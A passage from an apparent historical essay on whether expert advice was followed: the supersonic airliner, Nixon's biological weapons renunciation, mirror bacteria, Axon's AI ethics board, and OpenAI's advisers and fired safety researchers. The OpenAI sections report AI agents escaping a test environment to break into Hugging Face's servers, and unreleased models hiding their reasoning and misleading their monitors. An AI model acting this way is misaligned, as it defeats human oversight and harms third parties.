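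There had been one attempt at mutual restraint, in January 1966, when Stephen Enke, a Pentagon economist, flew to Paris and London to explore slowing the American programme and Concorde in proportion. He found the British gloomy about Concorde but unwilling to abandon it, partly because they feared a French veto on their entry to the Common Market. Somebody leaked his talks to the British press, and there was still no agreement when Congress stopped the American programme five years later.

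The lessons of the SST may apply less well to weapons, because losing to Concorde would not have put lives at risk. A country can recover from losing a market, whereas officials in 1950 feared that it might not recover from losing an arms race. But the SST's supporters did not treat it as purely commercial. Halaby had warned that the United States might come to depend on foreigners for supersonic military aircraft, and the Air Force wanted the technology after losing its B-70 bomber.

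The Senate's votes also fit the objection poorly. In August 1969 it kept Nixon's Safeguard missile defence by a single vote, and four months later it supported the airliner by 36 votes. If the lack of a military threat had been decisive, the airliner should have been more vulnerable than Safeguard. But the airliner had not yet faced a national argument like the one Safeguard had just been through. It later failed to survive one, as Safeguard had, so fear of the Soviet Union may well have won Safeguard its last few votes.

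Military secrecy probably mattered as much as fear. Shurcliff fought the SST entirely from public information, and Garwin could explain the plane's noise to a committee without revealing how to build a weapon. But in 1949, Truman forbade the GAC's members to discuss the Super in public.

### Concorde as a test of the advice

Concorde entered service in the mid-1970s and did roughly what the sceptics had predicted. Airlines had tentatively reserved 64 by October 1966, but the manufacturers built only 20. Air France and British Airways took seven each, and the other six never carried passengers, according to *Invention & Technology*'s "The Other SSTs". The two airlines paid far less than the list price, and the governments covered the rest with heavy subsidies. The Soviet Union built only 17 Tu-144s. Concorde did not take world leadership in aviation from the United States, though the fear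 that it would had been the main argument for competing with it.

Cancelling the airliner also did harm. HistoryLink reports that 7,500 layoffs followed, in a region already suffering from a slump at Boeing. Airlines had ordered 122 of the American aircraft, but these orders are weak evidence of demand, since most of Concorde's reservations never became purchases.

Concorde is an imperfect stand-in for Boeing's design, which would have carried about 300 people and might have cost less to run per seat. The opponents also helped make their forecast come true, because the FAA banned commercial sonic booms over land in 1972, which closed American overland routes to Concorde as well. Air & Space's *Why We Don’t Have an SST* argues that supersonic travel could be economical and blames politics and entrenched business interests for the lack of a successor when Concorde retired in 2003. Still, Garwin's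 panel only had to judge whether taxpayers should finance the aircraft Boeing was offering in 1969, and its advice on that question looks sound.

The warnings about the upper atmosphere are harder to judge, because Train was describing a fleet of 500 aircraft and the airlines flew 14 Concordes. By 1974 scientists thought the water vapour he had emphasised might matter less than he feared, and the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust might matter considerably more.

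## Biological weapons and mirror bacteria: advice that was accepted

Two months after Nixon overruled his scientists on the supersonic airliner, he took their advice to give up a class of weapons. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would destroy the ones it had, whatever other countries did. Most of the GAC had recommended the same kind of unconditional renunciation for the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier. PSAC proposed giving up biological weapons in the summer of 1969, and Lee DuBridge, who had just failed to stop the airliner, pressed for it inside the White House.

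### The American programme

Biological weapons spread disease among people, animals or crops. The United States began developing them during the Second World War. By 1969 it had a research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Its stocks of lethal agents were small by military standards and included 220 pounds of anthrax. Living agents decay, so the military had to keep replacing them. National Security Council staff reported in October 1969 that replacing the stock of wheat rust, a crop disease, took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000.

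The army also ran trials on people. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) quotes the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, who describes vaccinated soldiers, all Seventh-day Adventist volunteers, sitting in the Utah desert while the wind blew Q fever over them. In other trials, testers dropped light bulbs filled with a simulated agent in the New York subway and sprayed another from briefcases at Washington's airport.

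Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, visited Fort Detrick in 1963 while working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls asking his guide why the army made anthrax when the country already had nuclear weapons. The guide answered that anthrax would be cheaper. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop, because few countries could afford nuclear weapons and the United States gained from keeping it that way. He compared a cheap strategic weapon to hydrogen bombs at a dollar apiece.

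This argument appealed to American self-interest and did not require anyone to trust the Soviet Union or to believe that biological weapons were useless. But it assumed that other countries would copy what the Americans developed. Meselson later told PBS's *Plague War* that the weapons were cheap only in comparison with nuclear ones, since the American programme had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and employed thousands of technical staff. Poor countries could not easily have repeated that effort, but they would have had less to do if the United States had already shown which agents worked and how to spread them.

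### The review of 1969

Meselson got a chance to influence policy when Nixon made Henry Kissinger, Meselson's former colleague at Harvard, national security adviser. He wrote papers for Kissinger, and on 30 April 1969 he testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose hearing appears in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). The same day, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Kissinger for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of them to grow.

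The criticism mostly concerned chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. The army was also dumping old chemical munitions at sea, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In July 1969 a nerve gas leak on Okinawa sent American servicemen to hospital. But officials and the public usually discussed chemical and biological warfare together, under the abbreviation CBW, so accidents with nerve gas hurt both programmes.

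Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May. The Pentagon was late with its contribution, so he extended the deadline to October. Laird told an assistant secretary in a handwritten note that he had requested the study and was "most interested in it", according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

Meanwhile, PSAC finished its own study. It recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, and destroy its stocks without replacing them. DuBridge sent these recommendations to Kissinger on 22 October and endorsed them. He also wanted any renunciation to be widely publicized, because he thought the government's inconsistent policy had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

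Officials considered four options. The United States could keep a full range of biological weapons, keep only those meant to incapacitate people, do research for both attack and defence, or do research for defence alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the last option.

The National Security Council's staff explained why the weapons looked unpromising. A small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict the effects or confine them to the target. Retaliation in kind would also be slow. DuBridge told Nixon that an attack might take two weeks to become apparent and that retaliating might take another two. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably add little to the destruction. The staff saw an advantage in incapacitating agents only if the United States used them first, against a poor country that could not defend itself or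 respond.

### The Joint Chiefs' objections

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the National Security Council meeting of 18 November. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that biological weapons might deter an enemy from using its own. Without them, the United States would have to respond to a biological attack with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons, and a nuclear response could escalate. Agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years.

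Wheeler added that it was hard to verify what an enemy had. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had prepared a briefing that described American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions as "very limited". This was the Chiefs' best point, but it did not clearly support their conclusion. If the Soviet Union had a secret biological arsenal, the United States would need vaccines and warning systems with or without such weapons of its own.

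Wheeler backed away from this position later in the meeting. He said that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that they would like a minimal research programme aimed at defence. Laird then said flatly that biological weapons did not deter anyone and that the country should renounce them. He wanted to keep chemical weapons, which he thought did deter, and complained that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare too.

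### What Nixon renounced

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) sets out Nixon's orders. The United States renounced lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, even for retaliation. It would limit its biological programme to defensive research, such as immunisation and safety measures, and Laird would propose how to dispose of the stocks. Nixon also supported the aims of a British draft treaty against biological warfare.

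Nixon gave up much less on chemical weapons. The United States had already renounced the first use of lethal chemicals and now did the same for incapacitating ones, but it kept its chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. Nixon also agreed to ask the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Meselson had explained in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (1969), one of his papers for Kissinger, that the Protocol prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their development or production. Nixon's lawyers would say that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides, so the United States could keep using them in Vietnam.

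The memorandum also allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that researchers needed to understand to plan a defence. Such a clause was probably unavoidable, since nobody can test a vaccine against a weapon without knowing something about the weapon. But to outsiders, this research can look much like preparation for an attack.

Nixon had not said what he would do about toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Botulinum toxin comes from a bacterium but cannot reproduce or spread from person to person. DuBridge therefore agreed that toxins should be treated as chemicals, which would have let the military keep them. The stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an agent that causes severe food poisoning.

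At that time, however, the United States could make toxins only by growing bacteria, so keeping them would have required the kind of plant it had just promised to do without. The Joint Chiefs wanted the option of making toxins either from bacteria or by chemical synthesis, while the Pentagon's civilian leaders favoured research into synthesis. On 20 February 1970 Nixon's formal order rejected both methods and limited future work to defence. Metacast's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* (2024), a description of Meselson's interview, attributes this decision to Meselson alone. He did write a paper for Kissinger called *What Policy for Toxins?*, but Kissinger's staff had raised the issue themselves by mid-December.

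### Why the advice won

Officials' existing low opinion of biological weapons helped the advisers most. The Pentagon's civilian leaders were ready to believe what PSAC told them in 1969, whereas the GAC in 1949 had to persuade the military that it did not need a bomb the Joint Chiefs considered essential. Nuclear weapons were also a substitute because they could deter a large biological attack, much as the GAC had said fission bombs could deter a Soviet Super. And because Nixon kept chemical weapons, the military did not have to rely on nuclear weapons for every kind of retaliation.

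Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, doubts that the official view of the weapons was sincere. In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he points out that secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. He thinks Nixon's renunciation was partly an attempt to mislead other countries into thinking the weapons were not worth having, which would mean that the policy applied Meselson's argument.

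Tucker's evidence is compatible with the official reasoning, though. The National Security Council's staff knew that a small amount of an agent could infect a huge area, but they doubted that a general could use it to achieve a particular goal or protect his own side from it. A very deadly weapon can still be of little use to a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. It could be much more useful to a country with none, which is why Meselson wanted to stop such weapons from spreading.

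It is harder to tell how much the fear of cheap weapons influenced Nixon. Kissinger had Meselson's papers, but the October staff summary does not list the spread of the weapons as a reason to renounce them, and the minutes of the November meeting do not record anyone mentioning it. Officials talked about deterrence, public relations and the difficulty of retaliation.

Laird's support probably mattered more. As Nixon's Secretary of Defense, he had asked for the review and recommended renunciation, which left the Joint Chiefs isolated. Truman's secretary, by contrast, had pressed for the hydrogen bomb and personally delivered the Chiefs' paper to the president. Laird wanted to protect chemical weapons by giving up biological ones. The evening before the meeting, he told Kissinger that the public could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare. Mauroni, a former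 Army chemical officer, thinks this plan failed because Congress kept treating the two kinds of weapon together and obstructed the modernisation of chemical weapons.

Nixon also saw a political benefit. He told the meeting that he wanted a positive statement showing "the right leadership", and the day after the announcement he had Kissinger remind the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved it. Renouncing a weapon in 1949 would have opened Truman to charges of weakness, but in 1969, with protests against the Vietnam War at their height, it let Nixon appear as a peacemaker while giving up very little.

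### A treaty without inspectors

The British draft treaty had no provision for inspecting laboratories and factories, but United Nations agencies would have investigated complaints. Kissinger advised Nixon to support the draft in principle and settle the question of verification later, but governments never settled it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

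Fermi and Rabi had expected to detect a hydrogen bomb test from outside the Soviet Union, and the opponents of MIRVs had relied on watching missile flights. Outsiders had no comparable way to detect biological weapons. The tanks that grow anthrax can also grow bacteria for vaccines, and a small building can hold a militarily useful amount of anthrax.

The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which concealed much of the new work and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on plague and smallpox, and used then-new genetic engineering to make some agents resistant to antibiotics.

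In April and May 1979, anthrax killed between 66 and 300 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. The Soviet authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons plant, and the CIA asked Meselson, the scientist who had done most to win the American renunciation, to help assess the evidence. He thought for years that the meat story was plausible, and so was slow to recognise the clearest sign that the Soviet Union was cheating. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and a team led by Meselson visited the city and found that most victims had been downwind of a military laboratory.

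Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1975 a Senate committee discovered that the CIA had kept a small stock of toxins and disease agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, despite Nixon's orders. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. They came too late to explain why it expanded in the early 1970s, but the suspicion predated them. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme had said that spraying the Soviet Union with the bacteria that cause brucellosis could stop an invasion of Western Europe. Nixon did not always treat openness as the point of the reform. At the November meeting he suggested moving some research to the health department, where the government could "still get all the information you need" and the scientists would relax.

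Negotiators later drafted a protocol to add monitoring to the convention. In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft, saying that it doubted anyone could verify compliance and that inspections might expose defensive research and companies' secrets.

### Whether restraint was still the better choice

Critics of the renunciation can argue that Nixon gave up his bargaining position before he knew whether the Soviet Union would also disarm. He could have offered to destroy the American stocks in exchange for inspections. The Soviet government then built a large arsenal while the United States had nothing comparable. Mauroni argues that chemical and biological weapons provided a buffer between conventional and nuclear war, and without it a president facing a biological attack would have had fewer choices. The treaty may also have made Western governments complacent about a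 hidden threat.

Defenders can reply that the case for renunciation never depended on Soviet good faith. American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox. They would have allowed the United States to start another epidemic a few weeks later, although it could already destroy the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. There is also little reason to think that Soviet leaders would have accepted inspectors in return for a few hundred pounds of agent, since they firmly refused them in the missile talks. A continued American programme would have given them a better excuse for their own, and might have given other governments an example to follow and useful results to copy.

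The New York Times (1994) went further, writing that Nixon had acted just in time to avert an arms race based on genetic engineering. That gives Nixon too much credit, because the Soviet Union pursued such weapons anyway. But one country pursuing them was probably less dangerous than two, and the Soviet programme never gave Moscow a usable advantage.

The renunciation looks right even allowing for the cheating. The government's next steps are easier to criticise, because a country that gives up a weapon without being able to verify that its rivals have done so needs better intelligence and defences than before. Laird planned to halve spending on biological research, from about $20 million a year to $10 million. The first annual review, in February 1971, found that intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programmes was inadequate and recommended giving it higher priority.

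### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which could be dangerous and do not yet exist. Many of life's molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody create one unless compelling evidence shows that it would be safe. Some of them had previously hoped to create one.

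Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. The group feared lethal infections across many species, which no mirror antibiotic could stop once the bacteria had spread through the wild. It judged that scientists were at least a decade away from being able to make mirror bacteria. It asked funders not to support this work and proposed limits on precursors such as a complete mirror genome. Research on individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs, would continue.

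Researchers have mostly agreed with the advice not to create mirror bacteria. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the group does not believe anyone is now trying to make them. John Glass, a member of the group, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* but warns that prevention is proving difficult. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define red lines, according to ECOticias.

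Not everyone accepts the group's assessment. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), some speakers stressed the subject's uncertainty or suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism that can reproduce. One point raised there was that it was too early to identify measures to reduce the risk.

The advice has been easy to follow so far because the benefits of mirror bacteria look small and no government is counting on them. That could change if one country suspected another of building mirror bacteria. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore recommends that the United States work openly with China from the start, since an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

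## AI companies and their own advisers

The biologists who warned against mirror bacteria chose their own subject and published their own advice. A company's advisers have less freedom because the company picks them, decides what they may see, and usually hopes to sell the product they are judging.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police, set up an ethics board in 2018 to advise it on products that use AI. The members came from computer science, privacy law, policing and civil liberties. According to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), its job was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon offered each of the eleven members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings.

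Axon promised the board access to information and a say in new products at the earliest possible stage. In return, members signed non-disclosure agreements that left them free to discuss a product once Axon had made it public. If Axon dropped a product during development, members had to keep what they knew confidential, so the board might never be able to reveal that it had persuaded the company to drop a product. In practice, Axon agreed whenever members asked to tell reporters more. Most of the civil rights advocates Axon invited declined to join, some because of these agreements.

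### Face recognition on body cameras

The board spent most of its first year on software that matches a face on camera to a database of known people. Vendors often said such software was 99 per cent accurate, but the members thought this figure meant little unless the conditions were known. A body camera moves, and the face may be far away or badly lit. The software was also less reliable for women, young people and people of colour. Reducing false matches usually meant missing more true ones, and a false match might send an officer into a confrontation with an innocent person.

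In June 2019 the board advised Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products. This was closer to advice to postpone the technology than to forgo it. The members wanted police to wait at least until the software was far more accurate and worked equally well for every group. They also wanted evidence that it would do some good, and an open, democratic process before any city adopted it. They left open whether its use on body cameras could ever be justified.

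Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, accepted the recommendation. Complex reported him as saying that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". His promise covered only sales, whereas the board had asked Axon not to develop the products at all. Even so, Barry Friedman, a law professor on the board, applauded the decision in the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*.

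Axon gave up little by agreeing. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product. Body camera batteries also could not have powered continuous scanning through an officer's shift.

### The Taser drone

In spring 2022, Axon consulted the board about a small trial of a drone that could fire a Taser. Police would have used it only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

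They had not finished when a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith proposed stationing Taser drones in schools and other public places to stop mass shootings. AI surveillance cameras would help activate them. "Now is the time to make this technology a reality", he wrote (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). The plan was far more ambitious than the trial the board had just rejected, and Axon had not consulted the board about it.

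Nine members resigned four days later. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that before the announcement they had pleaded with the company to pull back. They thought the drone had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings, and they had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. They had always understood that they could only advise, and Axon had rejected their advice before, but this time it had also broken its commitment to consult them. Only eight members had voted against the smaller trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not voted against it.

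Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Friedman replied, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, that Axon was at least a couple of years from having a product, so no emergency required it to jump ahead. Friedman had the better argument, because a few more weeks of consultation would hardly have delayed a product that was years away, and the board was already working on the technical questions.

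Axon soon paused the project and said it had meant its announcement to start a conversation, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The resignations probably helped, but the company faced public opposition too. EFF (2022), a digital rights group that campaigned against the drone, also thanked the many people who had objected on social media.

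### What Axon did next

Axon remained interested in drones. Reilly reported in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, for The Markup, that the company later bought a maker of drones for the military. Smith's published vision for the Taser drone includes a fictional scenario in which the drone prevents a shooting at a day-care centre. Neither the purchase nor the scenario means that Axon has sold an armed drone to a police force.

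The company went further with face recognition: on 3 December 2025, up to 50 officers in Edmonton, Canada, began wearing Axon cameras equipped with it. No other police force in the world had tested such cameras, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The software looked for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as violent, armed or otherwise high-risk, and another 724 with at least one serious criminal warrant. Axon's director of responsible AI said the company wanted to limit the search to "folks with serious offenses", according to the Daily Excelsior's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

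In 2019 the board had discussed a similar use, searching for people on a local "most wanted" list. It saw benefits in finding the most serious violent offenders, but warned that most open warrants in the United States were for minor offences and that the warrant databases contained large racial disparities. Edmonton's choice of serious warrants deals with the first problem, but its much longer list depends on the police's own judgement of who is dangerous.

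Axon can fairly argue that trials are how a company finds out whether the technology is good enough. Police1 reported that officers did not learn of matches during their patrols and that staff checked the results for accuracy at the station. A false match therefore should not have led to an arrest on the street. The news agency UNB reported that the trial was also limited to daylight through December, which suggests that poor light was still a concern.

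But the board had wanted public debate and evidence of benefits first. Decoder.ca's *Edmonton Tests AI Body Cameras Amid Rising Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports that a former chair of the board warned that the technology was advancing without enough public scrutiny or independent evaluation. Axon would not say whose face recognition software it was using, which makes independent evaluation harder. In April 2026, when the trial was still under way, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab called it probably the riskiest police surveillance program of its kind she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026)).

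Competition does not seem to have forced Axon to test face recognition on its cameras. Its rival Motorola Solutions said it could also put face recognition on its cameras but had chosen, for now, not to use it to identify people proactively. Axon was the first to test a product that it had agreed six years earlier not to sell.

### OpenAI's well-being council

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced a group of outside advisers who would "help define what healthy interactions with AI should look like" (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). The same month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow sexual content for adults. When critics objected, he compared the plan to R-rated films and said that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025).

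*The Wall Street Journal* reported that all eight council members warned that sexual conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access the feature. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI kept working on the feature despite these warnings, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

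In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely but said the feature was still coming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The company's age check had been mistaking about 12 per cent of minors for adults, which could have let in some 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly under-age users. A better age check would address the council's concern about minors but not its concern about dependence, which also applies to adults. If OpenAI launches the feature once the check improves, it will have followed only part of the council's advice.

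### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Companies also hear warnings from their own employees. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the incident. On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to what employees have.

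About three weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It did not publish the details, but said each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

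The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had acted within the company's norms as they then stood, and that OpenAI had been making up its policies for the investigation as it went along. Each also described the reason they had been given:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported.
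- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.
- Wang said that it was for opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She wrote that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. If the rules were changing during the investigation, the researchers could have broken one in good faith. OpenAI would then have had a real violation to cite, and its other employees would still have had reason to worry about what was allowed.

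Researchers check many AI models by reading the reasoning that the models write out before they answer. In the letter, the three also warned that these checks were becoming less reliable, and recommended that no leading company make changes that weaken them further while companies depend on them for safety. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies for this purpose, so he was not asking OpenAI to hold back alone. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. In an internal memo, one of its research leaders wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

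### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

In November, the doubts of a much larger group became public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

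The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because unreleased models carried it out. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

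If either company releases its next model despite these staff warnings, it will not have overruled its advisers in the way that Truman overruled the GAC. Nobody formally asked the employees for a recommendation, and they did not make one together. Because the sources were anonymous, readers also cannot tell how many employees share each view or what evidence they have seen. The warnings still deserve attention because these employees know the unreleased models better than any outside board does.

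### What company advisers can do

Outside advisers lose little money by resigning. Under the 2019 terms, a member of Axon's board would have given up at most $15,000 a year. An employee who resigns in protest loses a job. Any adviser who leaves, whether an employee or an outsider, also loses access to the information that made the warning worth hearing. An adviser can protest this way only once. When Axon returned to face recognition, the members who had left in 2022 could criticise it only from outside.

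Publicity helped Axon's board more than its vote did. Its members' agreements let them speak about anything Axon had announced, so once Smith announced the drone, they could explain their objections under their own names. OpenAI's council had less influence over what the public heard, because its warnings came out through a newspaper. Employees who talk to reporters anonymously protect their jobs, but their claims are harder to check.

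Written terms can protect advisers or be used against them. Axon had promised to consult its board, so the members had a clear grievance when Smith ignored that promise, but they apparently had no way to stop him. OpenAI's confidentiality policies gave the company grounds for dismissing people whose work required them to talk to outsiders. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If the company's account is true, clear rules would also serve its own interests by making it harder to call a dismissal a pretext. After the Oppenheimer hearing of 1954, government scientists had similar reasons to wonder which advice might later count against them.

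The power to block a product would matter more than any of these, but neither Axon's board nor OpenAI's council had it. The Axon AI Ethics Board wrote in 2019 that the public could not rely entirely on companies to regulate themselves, and it asked governments to pass laws on face recognition. The three researchers more modestly asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company. Auditors could check warnings that now rest on the word of anonymous employees. But they could not stop a release, and since OpenAI offered the access voluntarily, it could presumably withdraw it.

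## What decided whether the advice was followed

The two tables below compare ten cases, beginning with those where the advice was not followed and ending with those where it was. They leave out James Franck's group in 1945 and the AI company employees who gave warnings in 2026, because nobody had formally asked either group for a recommendation. Nobody asked the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria either, but the tables include them because other biologists have so far acted on their advice.

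| Case | Advice | Conditional on rivals? | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Do not develop it | Six members no, two yes | Truman | Overruled |
| First hydrogen test, 1952 | Postpone it and seek a test ban | Yes | Acheson | Not passed on to Truman |
| British atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Do not build it | No | A few ministers | Rejected |
| MIRVs, 1969–70 | Seek a ban on both sides | Yes | Nixon | Overruled |
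| Taser drone, 2022 | Do not hold a trial | No | Axon's chief executive | Announced anyway, then paused |
| Sexual content in ChatGPT, 2025–26 | Warned of dependence and access by minors | No | OpenAI | Postponed, still planned |
| Supersonic airliner, 1969–71 | Stop paying for it | No | Nixon, then Congress | Nixon refused, Congress agreed |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Give them up | No | Nixon | Followed |
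| Face recognition on Axon cameras, 2019 | Do not develop it for now | No | Axon's chief executive | Followed until a trial in 2025 |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Do not create them without proof of safety | No | Scientists and funders | Followed so far |

| Case | Rival | Substitute | Way to check on rivals | Main sponsor | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Soviet Union | Fission bombs | Detecting tests | Joint Chiefs, McMahon | High |
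| First hydrogen test | Soviet Union | Fission bombs | Detecting tests | AEC, military | High |
| British atomic bomb | Soviet Union; also standing with the United States | American protection, promised in 1949 | UN control, never agreed | Chiefs of Staff, Portal, Bevin | High |
| MIRVs | Soviet Union | Existing missiles | Watching flight tests | Pentagon | Partial |
| Taser drone | None evident | Existing police equipment | Not needed | Chief executive | Until announced |
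| Sexual content in ChatGPT | None cited | ChatGPT without it | Not needed | Chief executive | Warnings leaked |
| Supersonic airliner | Concorde, Tu-144 | Ordinary jets | Public information | FAA, Boeing, two senators | Report secret, facts public |
| Biological weapons | Soviet Union | Nuclear and chemical weapons | None reliable | Joint Chiefs, weakly | Partial |
| Face recognition | Other camera makers | Ordinary body cameras | Not needed | None in 2019 | Partial |
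| Mirror bacteria | None known | Individual mirror molecules | Not settled | None | Low |

### Conditional advice did worse

In three cases, advisers made their recommendation conditional on what rivals did: Fermi and Rabi's pledge, the 1952 test ban and the MIRV ban. All three failed. In the four cases where somebody followed the advice, it was unconditional. This is surprising, because a country risks less by giving up a technology jointly than alone.

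Advice that depended on a rival's agreement was followed less often, partly because advisers tend to add that condition in the hardest cases, when they think giving up the technology alone would put their country at a disadvantage. Officials can also defeat such advice without rejecting it, by never making the offer to the rival. Nobody put the pledge or the test ban to Stalin, and Nixon forbade Gerard Smith to present his proposed freeze in the missile talks. By contrast, Nixon could give up biological weapons without anyone's agreement.

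Being able to check on rivals was not enough to get the advice followed either. Outsiders could watch for hydrogen bomb tests and missile flights, yet the advice was rejected in both cases. It was followed on biological weapons, which outsiders had no reliable way to find. Opponents of an agreement could also dispute whether the checks would work. McMahon accepted that the blast from a full-sized Super would be hard to miss, but told Truman he had heard that distant instruments would not detect deuterium and tritium after the explosion.

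### Rivalry

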